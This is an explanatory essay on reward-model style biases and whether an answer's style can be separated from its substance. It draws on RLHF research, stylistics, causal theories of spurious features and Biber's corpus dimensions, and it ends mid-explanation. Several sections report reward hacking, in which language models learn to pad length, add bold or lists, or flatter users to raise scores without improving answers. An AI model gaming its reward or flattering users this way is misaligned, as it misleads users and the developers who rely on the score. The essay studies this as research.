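# Can the style of a model response be separated from its substance for reward purposes?

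## Reward models and the idea that style is a bias

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the answer. Companies use these scores to train language models because they cannot ask a person to judge every answer produced during training. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

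Many reward models are known to give higher scores to answers that are long, full of bold type or confident in tone, even when a plainer answer is more correct. Researchers call these tendencies biases and have devised many ways of removing them, known as debiasing. Debiasing rests on the assumption, which few people argue for, that an answer's style (its wording and layout) can be distinguished from its substance (what it asserts, explains or does for the user).

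### How a preference becomes a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the preferred answer. The label may come from a paid annotator, a visitor to a public comparison site or another language model. To build the reward model, engineers usually start from an existing language model, which turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers. They then add a small final layer, the reward head, which converts the list into a single score. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard design.

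Nobody tells the model what score an answer ought to get. Training uses only the pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, connects scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of winning the comparison. Scores of 7 and 6 would give the same chance, since only the difference counts. If the annotator chose A, training adjusts the model slightly to widen the gap. If the annotator chose B, the adjustment goes the other way and is nearly three times as strong, because the model gave B only a 27 per cent chance.

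The label records which answer won, but not why. Perhaps the annotator chose B because A contained a mistake. If B was also longer and had a bulleted list, the training update that favors B also gives credit to its length and list. Over thousands of pairs, the effects of features unrelated to the labels cancel out, while features that tend to accompany the winning answer still affect the score, whether or not anybody meant to reward them. Features rewarded unintentionally are called spurious features.

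### What happens when a system optimises the score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the two typical ways developers use the score. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the language model itself, making high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. A common variant, direct preference optimisation (DPO), can use the reward model to pick the best and worst of several answers and train the language model on the resulting pairs.

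With each of these methods, a tiny difference in score can decide the outcome. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which two answers explain why leaves change colour in autumn. One is long, with paragraphs and bold type, and includes an invented "autumn hormone". The other is short, plain and correct. A widely used reward model scored the false answer −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the false answer a 50.4 per cent chance of being preferred. But a system that always keeps the higher-scoring answer would choose the false one every time.

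Reward hacking occurs when a language model learns to produce answers that score well without being better. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines the extreme case, over-optimisation, as the regime in which the proxy reward (the score) rises while the true reward (the quality the score stands for) falls. Over-optimisation is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. The 2022 scaling-law experiments showed the effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell.

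Style is an easy target for this process, because adding bold type takes less effort than improving an argument. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examines how preference data affects model behaviour. In a set of nearly 50,000 human votes, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. That difference alone doesn't prove bias, because the longer answers may also have been better. In a controlled test, the team removed every answer with bold type from a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the rest, and compared its scores for pairs of answers that were identical except for the bold. The bold version scored higher 57.5 per cent of the time. When the team added pairs in which the bold answer always won, amounting to 0.7 per cent of the data, the figure rose to 88 per cent. For lists, the same share of added pairs raised the win rate from 51 to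 77.5 per cent.

Language models that Zhang and colleagues trained against these reward models used more bold and more lists than before. The increase was largest with methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training. It occurred even with the reward model that had seen no bold answers, so removing those examples did not solve the problem.

The injected pairs all pointed the same way, whereas ordinary preference data has milder leanings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined these leanings in data that developers already use. Where only one of two answers was rich in jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on that data disagreed with the human majority on more than half of a set of pairs that differed mainly in jargon. The evidence that reward models amplify a human preference is weaker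 for lists. Annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5 per cent of the relevant training pairs, and the models chose it in 89.5 per cent of the rewritten test pairs, but human judges chose it about as often as the models did on those same test pairs. Across all five features in the study, the average correlation between a feature and human choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a reward model's choices.

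Training against an uncorrected reward model can make a model's answers longer with little gain in rated quality. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, this way. Its answers grew from 274 to 331 words on average, while another language model's rating of their quality rose from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. A second small model's rating rose more (3.85 to 4.02), though its answers grew less (301 to 318 words).

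When OpenAI rewarded a style it wanted in ChatGPT, it also reinforced a verbal habit it didn't want. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more frequent in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets in its audit, this reward was higher on average for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than for answers to the same problems without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but two thirds of the uses of "goblin". Both words also became more frequent in answers without that personality, at nearly the same relative rate. Part of the explanation is a loop in which rewarded answers contained the words, the model produced them more often, and developers reused some of those answers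 as training examples.

### What researchers have put on the spurious side

Most attempts to correct bias in reward models distinguish an answer's intended features, such as correctness and relevance, which should affect the reward, from spurious ones, which should not. Yang and colleagues count length, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing at the expense of accuracy) and style as spurious. In their example, changing the length of a mathematical solution without changing its quality should leave its score the same. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line between "task-related quality" and "task-irrelevant attributes", and applies it both to reward models and to language models prompted to act as judges.

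In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ask only that length make no difference to a reward model when correctness is fixed, a narrower aim than neutrality about length in general. They tested this on school mathematics problems, with correct answers of about 171 words and padded versions of about 477. An older reward model favoured the padded versions. Several newer ones, trained on data curated against verbosity, favoured the shorter answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

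Lists of spurious features differ. They go back at least to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which named verbosity bias. *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) added more features by studying the mistakes of automated judges, and *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) is among the latest additions. The table includes only features of the answer itself, so it leaves out factors like the order in which a judge sees two answers.

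| Feature | What draws the higher score | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Length or verbosity | More words or characters, whatever the quality | *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*; Park and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Bharadwaj and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues; Fein and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Shinoda and colleagues; *The Judge Can Debias Itself* |
| Paragraphs | More paragraph breaks | Shinoda and colleagues |
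| Bold text | More bold markers | Zhang and colleagues; Shinoda and colleagues |
| Lists | Bullets or numbers in place of prose | Zhang and colleagues; Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Exclamation marks | More of them, as in "Sure!" | Zhang and colleagues; Shinoda and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Word overlap with the prompt | A larger share of words that also occur in the prompt | Shinoda and colleagues |
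| Jargon | Technical terms where plain ones would do | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Vagueness | Many general claims over a few specific ones | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Concreteness | Specific details, numbers, complex terms | Park and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| Assertiveness or confidence | Certainty over hedging | Zhou and colleagues; Fein and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; *The Judge Can Debias Itself* |
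| Hedging | Cautious language, apart from the quality of the answer | Liu and colleagues |
| Sentiment | Cheerful or emotional tone | Zhou and colleagues; *The Judge Can Debias Itself* |
| Sycophancy | Agreement with the user, or flattery | Bharadwaj and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues; Fein and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |

These differ in how closely they are tied to meaning. A short script can count bold markers and delete them without changing any of the answer's claims. Word overlap is harder to separate from substance, since an answer that keeps to the topic will naturally reuse some of the prompt's words. Sycophancy is plainly a matter of meaning. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9. One answer corrects the user, and the sycophantic answer agrees. The two answers differ in what they assert as well as in tone, and the sycophantic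 one is false.

The entries for vagueness and concreteness conflict. Zhou and colleagues file concreteness under "superficial quality", next to length and formatting, and define it as a preference for specific details, including numbers and complex terminology. In their test pairs, the answer that should lose has the extra detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the opposite preference as the bias, so the vague answer should lose in their training pairs. Their specific answer about exercise mentions visceral fat, inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while their vague one says only that exercise "supports health" and the like.

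A reward model could satisfy both groups, but it would have to check whether the details are true and relevant. In Zhou and colleagues' concreteness example, the added detail is the statement that 0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90. The problem with that answer is its arithmetic. Whether specificity makes an answer better or worse depends on the substance of the details, so a correction that taught a reward model to ignore specificity would remove part of what the score is meant to measure.

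### Three questions

The assumption that style is a bias therefore bundles together three questions, and a yes to one of them does not settle the others.

Defining style without reference to content takes more than a list of examples. Zhou and colleagues describe superficial features in general terms, as surface attributes that go with apparent competence but need not reflect real performance on the task. To apply that description, one must already know what real performance consists of, so it still depends on content.

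It is hard to change a response's style without changing its content. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reported in 2023 that rephrasing an answer in another model's style while keeping its quality the same was difficult. Newer work has the same problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate added length by expanding a sentence on the benefits of exercise, but the longer version adds a recommendation to exercise at least 30 minutes a day. Zhou and colleagues had a second language model check their rewritten pairs against the original human preference, and 291 of the 500 pairs meant to test length passed. Some of the other 209 may have failed because the checking model disagreed with the human label from the start, but the loss is still large.

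Even where style can be isolated, researchers differ on whether a reward should ignore it. Zhang and colleagues consider a reward model unbiased if, given two answers that are identical except for bold type, it prefers each half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues think a reward model should choose the answer with the altered style as often as people do. If readers prefer a numbered list of instructions to the same instructions in a block of prose, a reward model that shares their preference is biased by Zhang's standard but accurate by Bharadwaj's.

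## Theory: what style, meaning and spurious correlation would have to be

Zhang's standard and Bharadwaj's both depend on the assumption that a numbered list and a block of prose can be the same answer in two styles. Literary scholars debated that idea long before reward models existed. Stylistics, the branch of linguistics that studies how texts are written, distinguishes three positions. Dualists hold that the same content can be worded in several ways. Monists hold that any change of wording changes the meaning. Pluralists hold that a sentence serves several functions at once, so rewording it may change one function and leave another intact.

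### One content in several wordings

Dualism is close to common sense. Prince, in *Worlds with Style*, describes the traditional idea of style as "the how of a what". Ping-pong players can play casually or with a lot of showboating, but if they follow the same rules, they are playing the same game.

The best argument for dualism is that people paraphrase, translate and summarise all the time, and can tell when somebody has done it badly. A translator can make a mistake only if the original contains something to preserve. "The committee rejected the plan" and "The plan was rejected by the committee" differ in grammar and emphasis, but nobody can describe a situation in which one is true and the other false.

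The German logician Gottlob Frege built a theory on this kind of comparison. He called the part of a sentence's meaning that can be true or false the "thought", and most of the rest "colouring". In his examples, "cur" has the same sense as "dog" and adds only the speaker's contempt, while "but" contributes the same to the thought as "and" and adds a hint of contrast. As a rough test, two sentences express the same thought if nobody who understands both could accept one and reject the other.

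The test suggests that reward models should score the thought and ignore the colouring. "He died" and "he passed away" express the same thought, so the difference between them is style. "The drug works" and "the drug may work" express different thoughts, because someone who has read two small, inconclusive trials can accept that the drug may work without accepting that it does. If a writer turns a paragraph into a bulleted list and keeps every sentence, each sentence still expresses the same thought, so the bullets count as style.

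Frege's own example is a problem for the test, however. A dog lover may well accept "dogs are adorable" and reject "curs are adorable", although they are supposed to express the same thought. The contempt conveyed by "curs" seems to affect what people are willing to assert.

In the 1960s the critic Richard Ohmann tried to make dualism exact by using Noam Chomsky's transformational grammar, which analysed a complex sentence as a set of simple "kernel" sentences joined by grammatical operations. Applying different operations to the same kernels should give the same content in another style. Hendricks points out in *The Notion of Style* that Ohmann never produced such a second version. Ohmann took a passage from William Faulkner's "The Bear", undid several of the operations, admitted that this had destroyed the style, and then described Faulkner's style by listing the operations.

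Hendricks thinks the difficulty is more fundamental than an unfinished programme. Pianists who play a Mozart concerto differently all share a score, but Faulkner and Ernest Hemingway never wrote the same thing, so their styles can't be measured against any common content. Critics get round this by using a looser standard, which Hendricks calls global paraphrase, in which two passages need only share a broad topic, such as the description of a room. Two chatbots' answers to a question about back pain are normally paraphrases only in this loose sense. They may disagree on every claim, so we learn little about style alone by comparing them.

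Hendricks is more favourable to dualism at the level of the sentence. "The baby arrived prematurely" and "The baby came too soon" differ in meaning, because "prematurely" refers to a pregnancy shorter than normal and "too soon" need not. But "He consulted an ophthalmologist" and "He went to see an eye doctor" seem to mean the same thing, and differ in how educated the speaker sounds or how formal the occasion is. Hendricks accepts that one content can have several wordings in cases like this, where the choice of words reflects the situation (linguists call these varieties registers). Dualism is most convincing in these cases, and a chatbot makes a similar choice when it picks a formal or a chatty tone for the same instructions.

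### Wordings that carry a meaning of their own

The case for monism rests on texts whose grammar is part of the message. *Language Crafted*, a study of syntax in literature, cites Seymour Chatman's analysis of the participles in John Milton's *Paradise Lost*. Many of them describe actions without naming who performs them, and Chatman argues that God is the implied agent. A paraphrase that named God would state what Milton only implied through grammar. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made the more general claim that no two words have exactly the same meaning. If Goodman is right, a paraphrase can only approximate the meaning of the original.

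In ordinary prose, a choice of words can also lead a hearer to a conclusion that the words do not state. The philosopher H. P. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. Hearers assume that a speaker gives enough information and not too much, has evidence for what they say, keeps to the point and speaks clearly. When a speaker appears to depart from this, hearers look for a reason. In one of Grice's examples, a reviewer writes that a singer produced sounds closely matching the score of a song, instead of writing that the singer sang it, and readers conclude that the singing was awful.

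Substance has to include at least some implicatures, because users act on what an answer leads them to believe, including what it never states. A dualist can reply that an implicature lies outside the content because a speaker can cancel it, as the reviewer could have done by adding that the performance was lovely. But suppose a doctor has read a large trial showing conclusively that a drug works, and tells a patient only that it "may work". The statement is literally true, but the patient goes home thinking that the evidence is weak. A reward model that checked only literal assertions would find nothing wrong with this answer.

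Layout can also create or remove implicatures. When "The pump failed. The engine overheated. The driver stopped the bus." appears in a paragraph, most readers will assume that each event caused the next. As bullets on a maintenance form, the same sentences could be three separate complaints from three different days. Numbering them would restore the order, but not necessarily the causes. The sentences are the same in each layout, and by Frege's test so are the thoughts they express. How much a list changes what readers infer depends on whether the sentences relied on their neighbours. The opening hours of three museums lose nothing as bullets and are easier to use that way.

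Absolute monism runs into difficulty. *Language Crafted* quotes the literary theorist Stanley Fish's conclusion that "the notions of the 'same' or 'different' texts are fictions", and objects that Fish's own criticism depends on readers responding to a poem in similar ways. Fish later explained such agreement by "interpretive communities", groups of people who share habits of reading. Conceding that readers agree in this way is enough for most practical purposes, because a chatbot's annotators and users also share habits of reading. A monist who doesn't concede it has no way to tell a small change from a large one. "He passed away" and "he recovered" would both be departures from "he died". Once monists admit degrees of difference, they must ask how much meaning is lost when the style changes, and what kind, and a dualist could accept that question too.

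### Style as function and as signature

Pluralists answer the question about kinds of meaning. The linguist M. A. K. Halliday distinguished three functions that language performs together. The ideational function represents events, things and their relations. The interpersonal function expresses the speaker's attitude and relation to the hearer, and the textual function ties sentences to one another and to their setting. These distinctions explain why dualists and monists can each find convincing examples. "He passed away" keeps the ideational meaning of "he died" but changes the interpersonal one. Bullets mainly affect the textual function, but the bus example shows that this can also change which events a reader thinks caused which.

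Hedges make it hard to turn Halliday's scheme into a rule for rewards. Halliday placed words such as "may" and "probably" under the interpersonal function, because they give the speaker's judgement of how likely something is. By Frege's test, however, they are part of the thought. A developer who equated substance with ideational meaning would therefore record "the drug works" as the same content as "the drug may work", in a bolder style. Pluralism describes well what a hedge does, but the developer still has to decide which functions the reward should cover.

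If substance includes what an answer does for the user, whether tone counts as substance depends on the prompt. When a user asks for help with a note to a bereaved colleague, the note's main purpose is interpersonal, and "passed away" may be better than "died" because it is gentler, a quality that Frege's theory treats as colouring. Tone is therefore part of the note's substance. In a summary of a medical record, "died" is clearer and tone hardly matters. A list of stylistic features that ignores the prompt can't capture this difference.

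According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005), Goodman rejected the contrast between style and content altogether, since a writer's habit of choosing social issues over battles is part of that writer's style. For Goodman, stylistic features are those aspects of what a work says, exemplifies or expresses that are "characteristic of author, period, place, or school". (To exemplify a feature is to serve as a sample of it, as a tailor's swatch does for its colour and texture but not its size.) Like a signature, style helps identify who made the work, when and where. Prince similarly observes that people call a story "Kafkaesque" because of the world it depicts, whatever its sentences are like.

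ChatGPT's goblins were style in this sense, because they showed which model had written the answer. A habit of ending every medical answer with advice to see a doctor is also style in this sense. But that advice is a claim about what the user should do, and in some answers it is the most important claim. If developers trained a reward model to ignore everything characteristic of a particular language model, it would also ignore some good content.

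Computer scientists have mostly been dualists about style and content. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) surveys style transfer, the automatic rewriting of a text in another style. It says the task rests on the belief that style and content are separate, so that a system can change one and keep the other. In its example of a shift from formal to informal, "Please, let us know of your needs" becomes "What do you want?" Neither sentence is true or false, so a test based on truth can't distinguish them, although a hotel guest would notice the difference. The survey adds that the content of the two texts has to be similar "for some definition of 'similar'", and asks whether every style can be transferred.

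### Correlation and sensitivity to change

With causal theory, we can avoid defining style and ask instead what would happen to the label if a feature of the text changed. The discussion began with classifiers, models that sort texts into categories, particularly those that had learned to rely on telltale words.

Gardner and colleagues (2021) proposed a strict criterion for spurious features, which Eisenstein (2022) describes and criticises in *Informativeness and Invariance*. Under this criterion, a word is free of spurious correlation only if every label is equally likely given that word alone. If reviews are labelled positive or negative, "amazing" would have to appear in as many negative reviews as positive ones. Gardner and colleagues concluded that in a task requiring real understanding of language, "all simple correlations between input features and output labels are spurious".

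Their argument is that context can reverse the contribution of any word. "Amazing" is praise in "the pizza was amazing" but not in "the pizza was the furthest possible thing from amazing". A classifier that relies on "amazing" is reliable only if such reversals are rare, and they may be more common in a new set of texts. In preference data, a word such as "because" might appear more often in the winning answers, since good answers tend to explain things. By this sweeping criterion, its correlation with winning would be just as spurious as that of bold type.

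Eisenstein replies that a feature can correlate with a label without affecting it, or affect it without correlating with it. The argument uses an artificial set of restaurant reviews. Each sentence has a food, a linking verb and an adjective phrase, as in "The pizza / was / delicious". The label is the sentiment, which by construction depends only on the verb and the adjective phrase.

A small grammar generates the sentences with fixed probabilities. A number α controls how often pizza goes with praise. Praise of pizza and criticism of sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, while criticism of pizza and praise of sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, each common combination has a probability of 40 per cent and each rare one 10 per cent. Four fifths of the sentences about pizza are then positive, so a classifier could do quite well by looking only at the food. But replacing "pizza"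 with "sushi" in "The pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive, so the food has no effect on the sentiment even though it predicts it.

Negation produces the opposite case. A positive review can contain "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one can contain "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". If all four forms are equally common, "delicious" and "wasn't" each occur as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. Neither word alone predicts the sentiment, yet changing "was" to "wasn't" always reverses it.

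Suppose, more realistically, that 90 per cent of the reviews of each sentiment use a verb without negation. "Delicious" then signals praise nine times out of ten, while "wasn't" still predicts nothing, because it appears in a tenth of the good reviews and a tenth of the bad ones. Gardner's criterion would classify "delicious" as spurious but not "wasn't", although the sentiment depends on both. Eisenstein concludes that real language will almost never satisfy the criterion, and that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense.

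Correlations in preference data are therefore limited evidence about which features a reward model should ignore. If the winning answers in a dataset are longer on average, length may have made them better or merely accompanied something else that did. The absence of a correlation doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant either. Hedged answers might win exactly half their comparisons because hedges improve answers to open questions and spoil answers to settled ones. A developer who saw the 50 per cent win rate and trained the reward model to ignore hedges would make it worse at judging both.

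Eisenstein's framework treats the text as the cause of the label, partly because annotators have to read a text before they can label it. In preference data, if an annotator votes for an answer because they like its bold type, the bold type has caused the vote. It is then not spurious with respect to the recorded vote, unlike pizza, which was spurious with respect to sentiment. Calling it spurious requires a different label, such as the vote the annotator would have cast after checking the facts. Zhang's and Bharadwaj's standards differ on which label to use. Causal theory cannot settle that choice, and Eisenstein argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

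### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers use "spurious" for two different kinds of feature. Some are irrelevant to the label. For example, changing the director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" leaves the review positive. Others matter, but only in combination with the rest of the text. For example, a sentence stating that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts one stating that it "will not grow", but a reader couldn't tell whether they conflict if "not" were blanked out.

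The distinction rests on two probabilities, adapted from the study of causes. For a feature and a label y,

Probability of necessity = P(the label would differ from y without the feature | the feature is present and the label is y)

Probability of sufficiency = P(the label would be y with the feature | the feature is absent and the label is not y)

The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency both depend on a text that nobody wrote, the example as it would have been with the feature changed. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts. They admit that this definition is strict, since context can change the effect of almost any feature. In practice, they treat features with high sufficiency as not spurious, and call the rest irrelevant if their necessity is low and necessary if it is high.

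In an invented example, 100 accurate medical answers contain the hedge "may", and deleting it would make 70 of them inaccurate, so the probability of necessity is 0.7. Another 100 answers are inaccurate and lack "may". Adding it would correct only the 15 whose sole fault was overconfidence, so the probability of sufficiency is 0.15. With these numbers, "may" is like "not" in that it is often necessary for accuracy but rarely sufficient. For an exclamation mark after "Sure", both probabilities would be about zero.

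Researchers call a label counterfactually invariant to a feature when changing the feature never changes any example's label. They can also require a model's output to be invariant, and several debiasing methods train reward models towards this. The requirement is right for the exclamation mark, because "Sure!" and "Sure." should get the same score, but wrong for "may". In 70 of the 100 pairs made by deleting "may", one answer is accurate and the other is not. An invariant model has to give both answers the same score, so it can do no better than chance at picking the accurate one in those pairs.

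Joshi and colleagues found the same contrast in classifiers trained for natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To create an irrelevant feature, they put "!!" in a quarter of the examples and arranged for 90 per cent of those to have the label "neutral". They used negation and word overlap as necessary features. Some remedies balance the training data until the feature no longer predicts the label, and others remove the feature from the model's internal representation of the text. Both kinds work against irrelevant features. With necessary features, balancing did not make accuracy equal across examples with different values of the feature, and removing the feature from the representation significantly hurt performance.

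Necessary features also complicate testing. A tester can check whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature by changing that feature and seeing whether the output changes. But removing "not" should change the output, so the tester has to keep the word and vary its surroundings, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences that share most of their words although neither follows from the other. It got 93.6 per cent right on pairs from a standard dataset and 56.2 per cent on pairs from a purpose-built challenge set. The challenge pairs used constructions that were rare in training, so the lower score reflects both reliance on shared words and failure to process unfamiliar grammar. A test that sets a long wrong answer against a short right one has the same weakness, because a reward model may fail it either by favouring length or by missing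 the error.

A feature's category can also change with context. Joshi and colleagues mention the film title "Titanic", which is normally irrelevant to the sentiment of a review but matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Exclamation marks appear on several lists of spurious features, but the one in "5! = 120" is essential because it means "factorial".

### When "the same answer without the hedge" exists

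For a reward model, counterfactual invariance to style means that

r(prompt, answer in style s) = r(prompt, the same answer in style s′)

for every answer and every pair of styles. The formula presupposes that the second answer exists. In Eisenstein's restaurant reviews this is easy to guarantee, because each sentence has separate slots and one can change the food without touching the adjective. Joshi and colleagues suggest simulating such a change by having a language model fill a blank with another word that fits. In both cases "the same" means that the other words stay as they are.

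In debiasing, keeping an answer "the same" has to mean keeping its claims, which can differ from keeping its other words. Deleting "may" from "the drug may work" leaves the other words in place, apart from a verb ending, but makes the claim stronger. Any rewording that keeps the original claim, such as "the evidence for the drug is inconclusive" or "the drug has an even chance of working", still marks it as less than certain and is therefore a hedge itself. A text that makes the same claim without a hedge is as impossible as a rectangle with the same width and area but a different height, so a reward model cannot score it correctly or incorrectly.

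Other hedges can be removed with little or no change in meaning. "I think seven times eight is 56" and "seven times eight is 56" make the same arithmetical claim, and "I think" should not affect anyone's confidence in it. "You might want to save your work first" is a polite way of telling the user to save their work first. "May possibly" can lose its second word without much harm. Whether a hedge is removable depends on whether there is any real doubt to express, so a list of hedging words is not enough to identify the removable ones.

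Length raises a different problem because no separate part of a text determines it, although Joshi and colleagues note that their framework also covers features such as text length. An editor could cut a 300-word answer to 150 words by removing repetition, examples, half of the reasoning, or a warning the user needed. "The same answer at half the length" therefore doesn't specify a particular text, and the effect on quality depends on which words are removed. Epidemiologists face a similar difficulty when they ask what would happen if a patient weighed ten kilograms less, because diet, exercise and illness all reduce weight but have very different effects on health.

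Tone can be easy to separate from substance in one part of a response and hard in another. An editor can delete "Great question!" from the start of an answer without changing any of its claims. But if the same answer describes a fatal flaw in the user's business plan as "one thing worth another look", that wording is friendlier than "this will bankrupt you" and also understates the danger. To change only the tone, the editor would need a sentence that is gentle but equally alarming. One may exist ("I'm sorry to say this, but I think the plan would bankrupt you"), but finding it takes judgement about the plan as well as about tone.

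### What the theories predict

The theories lead to different expectations about the three features most often in dispute.

| Theory | Length | Hedging | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dualism, with Frege's test | Words that add no claim are style | "May" is content; a polite "I think" can be style | Style, provided the claims stay the same |
| Monism | Every cut costs some meaning | Every hedge counts, if only a little | A new tone is a new message |
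| Pluralism, with Halliday's functions | Depends on whether the extra words inform, reassure or organise | Interpersonal, though it also tells the user how far to trust a claim | Part of the job when the user wants comfort, marginal in a data summary |
| Grice's implicature | Readers assume that extra detail has a point | A weak claim suggests weak evidence | Indirect wording can convey a judgement |
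| Goodman's signature | A model's usual length is style | Habitual caveats are style even when they are true | A recognisable manner is style, and so is a habitual choice of topics |
| Causal theory | "Shorter" is not a single change, so invariance is ill defined until one says what to cut | Often necessary and not sufficient, so full invariance is wrong | Irrelevant in a greeting, necessary where softening alters the verdict |

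Rewriting experiments can test some of these expectations. If dualism is right, a careful writer should be able to change the length or tone of most answers without a checker finding that any claim has changed. Monism implies that some difference will always remain, while pluralism implies that the size of the difference will depend on which feature is changed and on the purpose of the text.

Causal theory predicts that a reward model made fully invariant to hedging would lose little accuracy on questions with settled answers. It may even improve on them if annotators had been rewarding unwarranted confidence. But on questions where the evidence is mixed, the model should become unable to tell a calibrated answer from an overconfident one. An average over both kinds of question could hide this failure.

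## Corpus studies: how features of style vary together across registers

The causal definitions deal with one feature at a time, such as a hedge or an exclamation mark. In real texts, features of style vary together. A chatty answer usually has more contractions, more uses of "you" and fewer nouns than a formal one. Corpus linguists, who study language by counting its features in large collections of texts, have measured these patterns for decades. Their standard tool is multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber set out in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988).

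### How Biber found the dimensions

Biber compared 23 registers, including telephone calls, romance fiction, newspaper reports and official documents. According to the University of Bamberg's *2.3 Dimensions of English*, most of the texts came from two existing collections, one with about 500 texts in 15 genres and the other with 87 spoken texts. Biber added personal and professional letters.

The analyst first counts 67 features in each text. Most are grammatical, such as past-tense verbs, passives and relative clauses. Others are defined by short lists of words, which Lancaster University's *Unit 21 Conversation and speech in American English* provides for students who want to repeat the analysis. "General hedges" include "maybe", "almost" and "sort of". "Amplifiers" include "very" and "totally", and "possibility modals" are "can", "could", "may" and "might". "Private verbs", such as "think"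 and "know", describe mental states and acts. The analyst then converts the counts to rates, for example per 1,000 words, to compare long and short texts.

The next step is a factor analysis, which measures how strongly each feature correlates with every other across the texts and derives a few underlying variables, called factors, to account for those correlations. Each feature has a loading on each factor, a number usually between −1 and 1 that shows how closely the feature is associated with the factor. Biber considered only loadings beyond ±0.30, as the University of Bamberg's *2.1 Summary* explains, and rotated the factors so that each had a clearer set of features.

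The computer does not know what a factor means. Biber looked at the features that loaded on each one, asked what they do for speakers and writers, and named the factor accordingly. An interpreted factor is called a dimension. These are the loadings on the first and largest, for the features that matter most in disputes about reward models:

| Feature | Loading on Dimension 1 |
|---|---|
| Private verbs | 0.96 |
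| Contractions | 0.90 |
| Second-person pronouns | 0.86 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.74 |
| General hedges | 0.58 |
| Amplifiers | 0.56 |
| Possibility modals | 0.50 |
| Attributive adjectives (as in "a serious fault") | −0.47 |
| Prepositions | −0.54 |
| Nouns | −0.80 |

The features with positive loadings are typical of real-time conversation, and those with negative loadings are typical of writing by people who have time to pack information into a sentence. Biber therefore called the dimension "involved versus informational production". Telephone and face-to-face conversations score around 35 on it, and academic prose scores around −15.

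Hedges and amplifiers have almost the same loading on Dimension 1, although "maybe" and "totally" express opposite degrees of confidence. Both are common when people talk about their own views, so a high score indicates that a text is involved but doesn't measure how sure its author is. Academic writers hedge in other ways, such as with "seem" and "appear", so counting only "maybe" and "sort of" would miss many of the hedges in a scientific article. "Seem" and "appear" load on a small seventh factor (0.35), which researchers have called "academic hedging" and often leave out because so few features define it.

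The six dimensions that most studies use are as follows.

| Dimension | Features that raise the score | Features that lower it | Registers at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Involved or informational production | Private verbs, contractions, "I" and "you" | Nouns, long words, prepositions | Telephone calls high, official documents low |
| 2. Narrative or non-narrative concerns | Past tense, third-person pronouns | None of its own | Romance fiction high, broadcasts low |
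| 3. Explicit or situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nominalisations such as "inspection" | Adverbs of time and place | Official documents high, broadcasts low |
| 4. Overt expression of persuasion | Infinitives, "will" and "would", "if", "must" | None | Professional letters high, broadcasts low |
| 5. Abstract or non-abstract information | Passives, "therefore", "however" | None of its own | Academic prose high, telephone calls low |
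| 6. Elaborating information in real time | "That" clauses, "this" and "those" before a noun | None of its own | Speeches high |

Possibility modals load mainly on Dimension 1, but also on Dimension 4 (0.37), because people use them to argue as well as to chat.

### Scoring two short answers

To place a text on a dimension, the analyst first standardises each rate, as the University of Bamberg's *Dimension scores* describes:

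z = (rate in this text − average rate in the reference texts) / standard deviation in the reference texts

A z of 1 means the text is one standard deviation above average for that feature. The dimension score is the sum of the z values for features with positive loadings, minus the sum for those with negative loadings. The loadings determine which features are included and with what sign, but all included features count equally.

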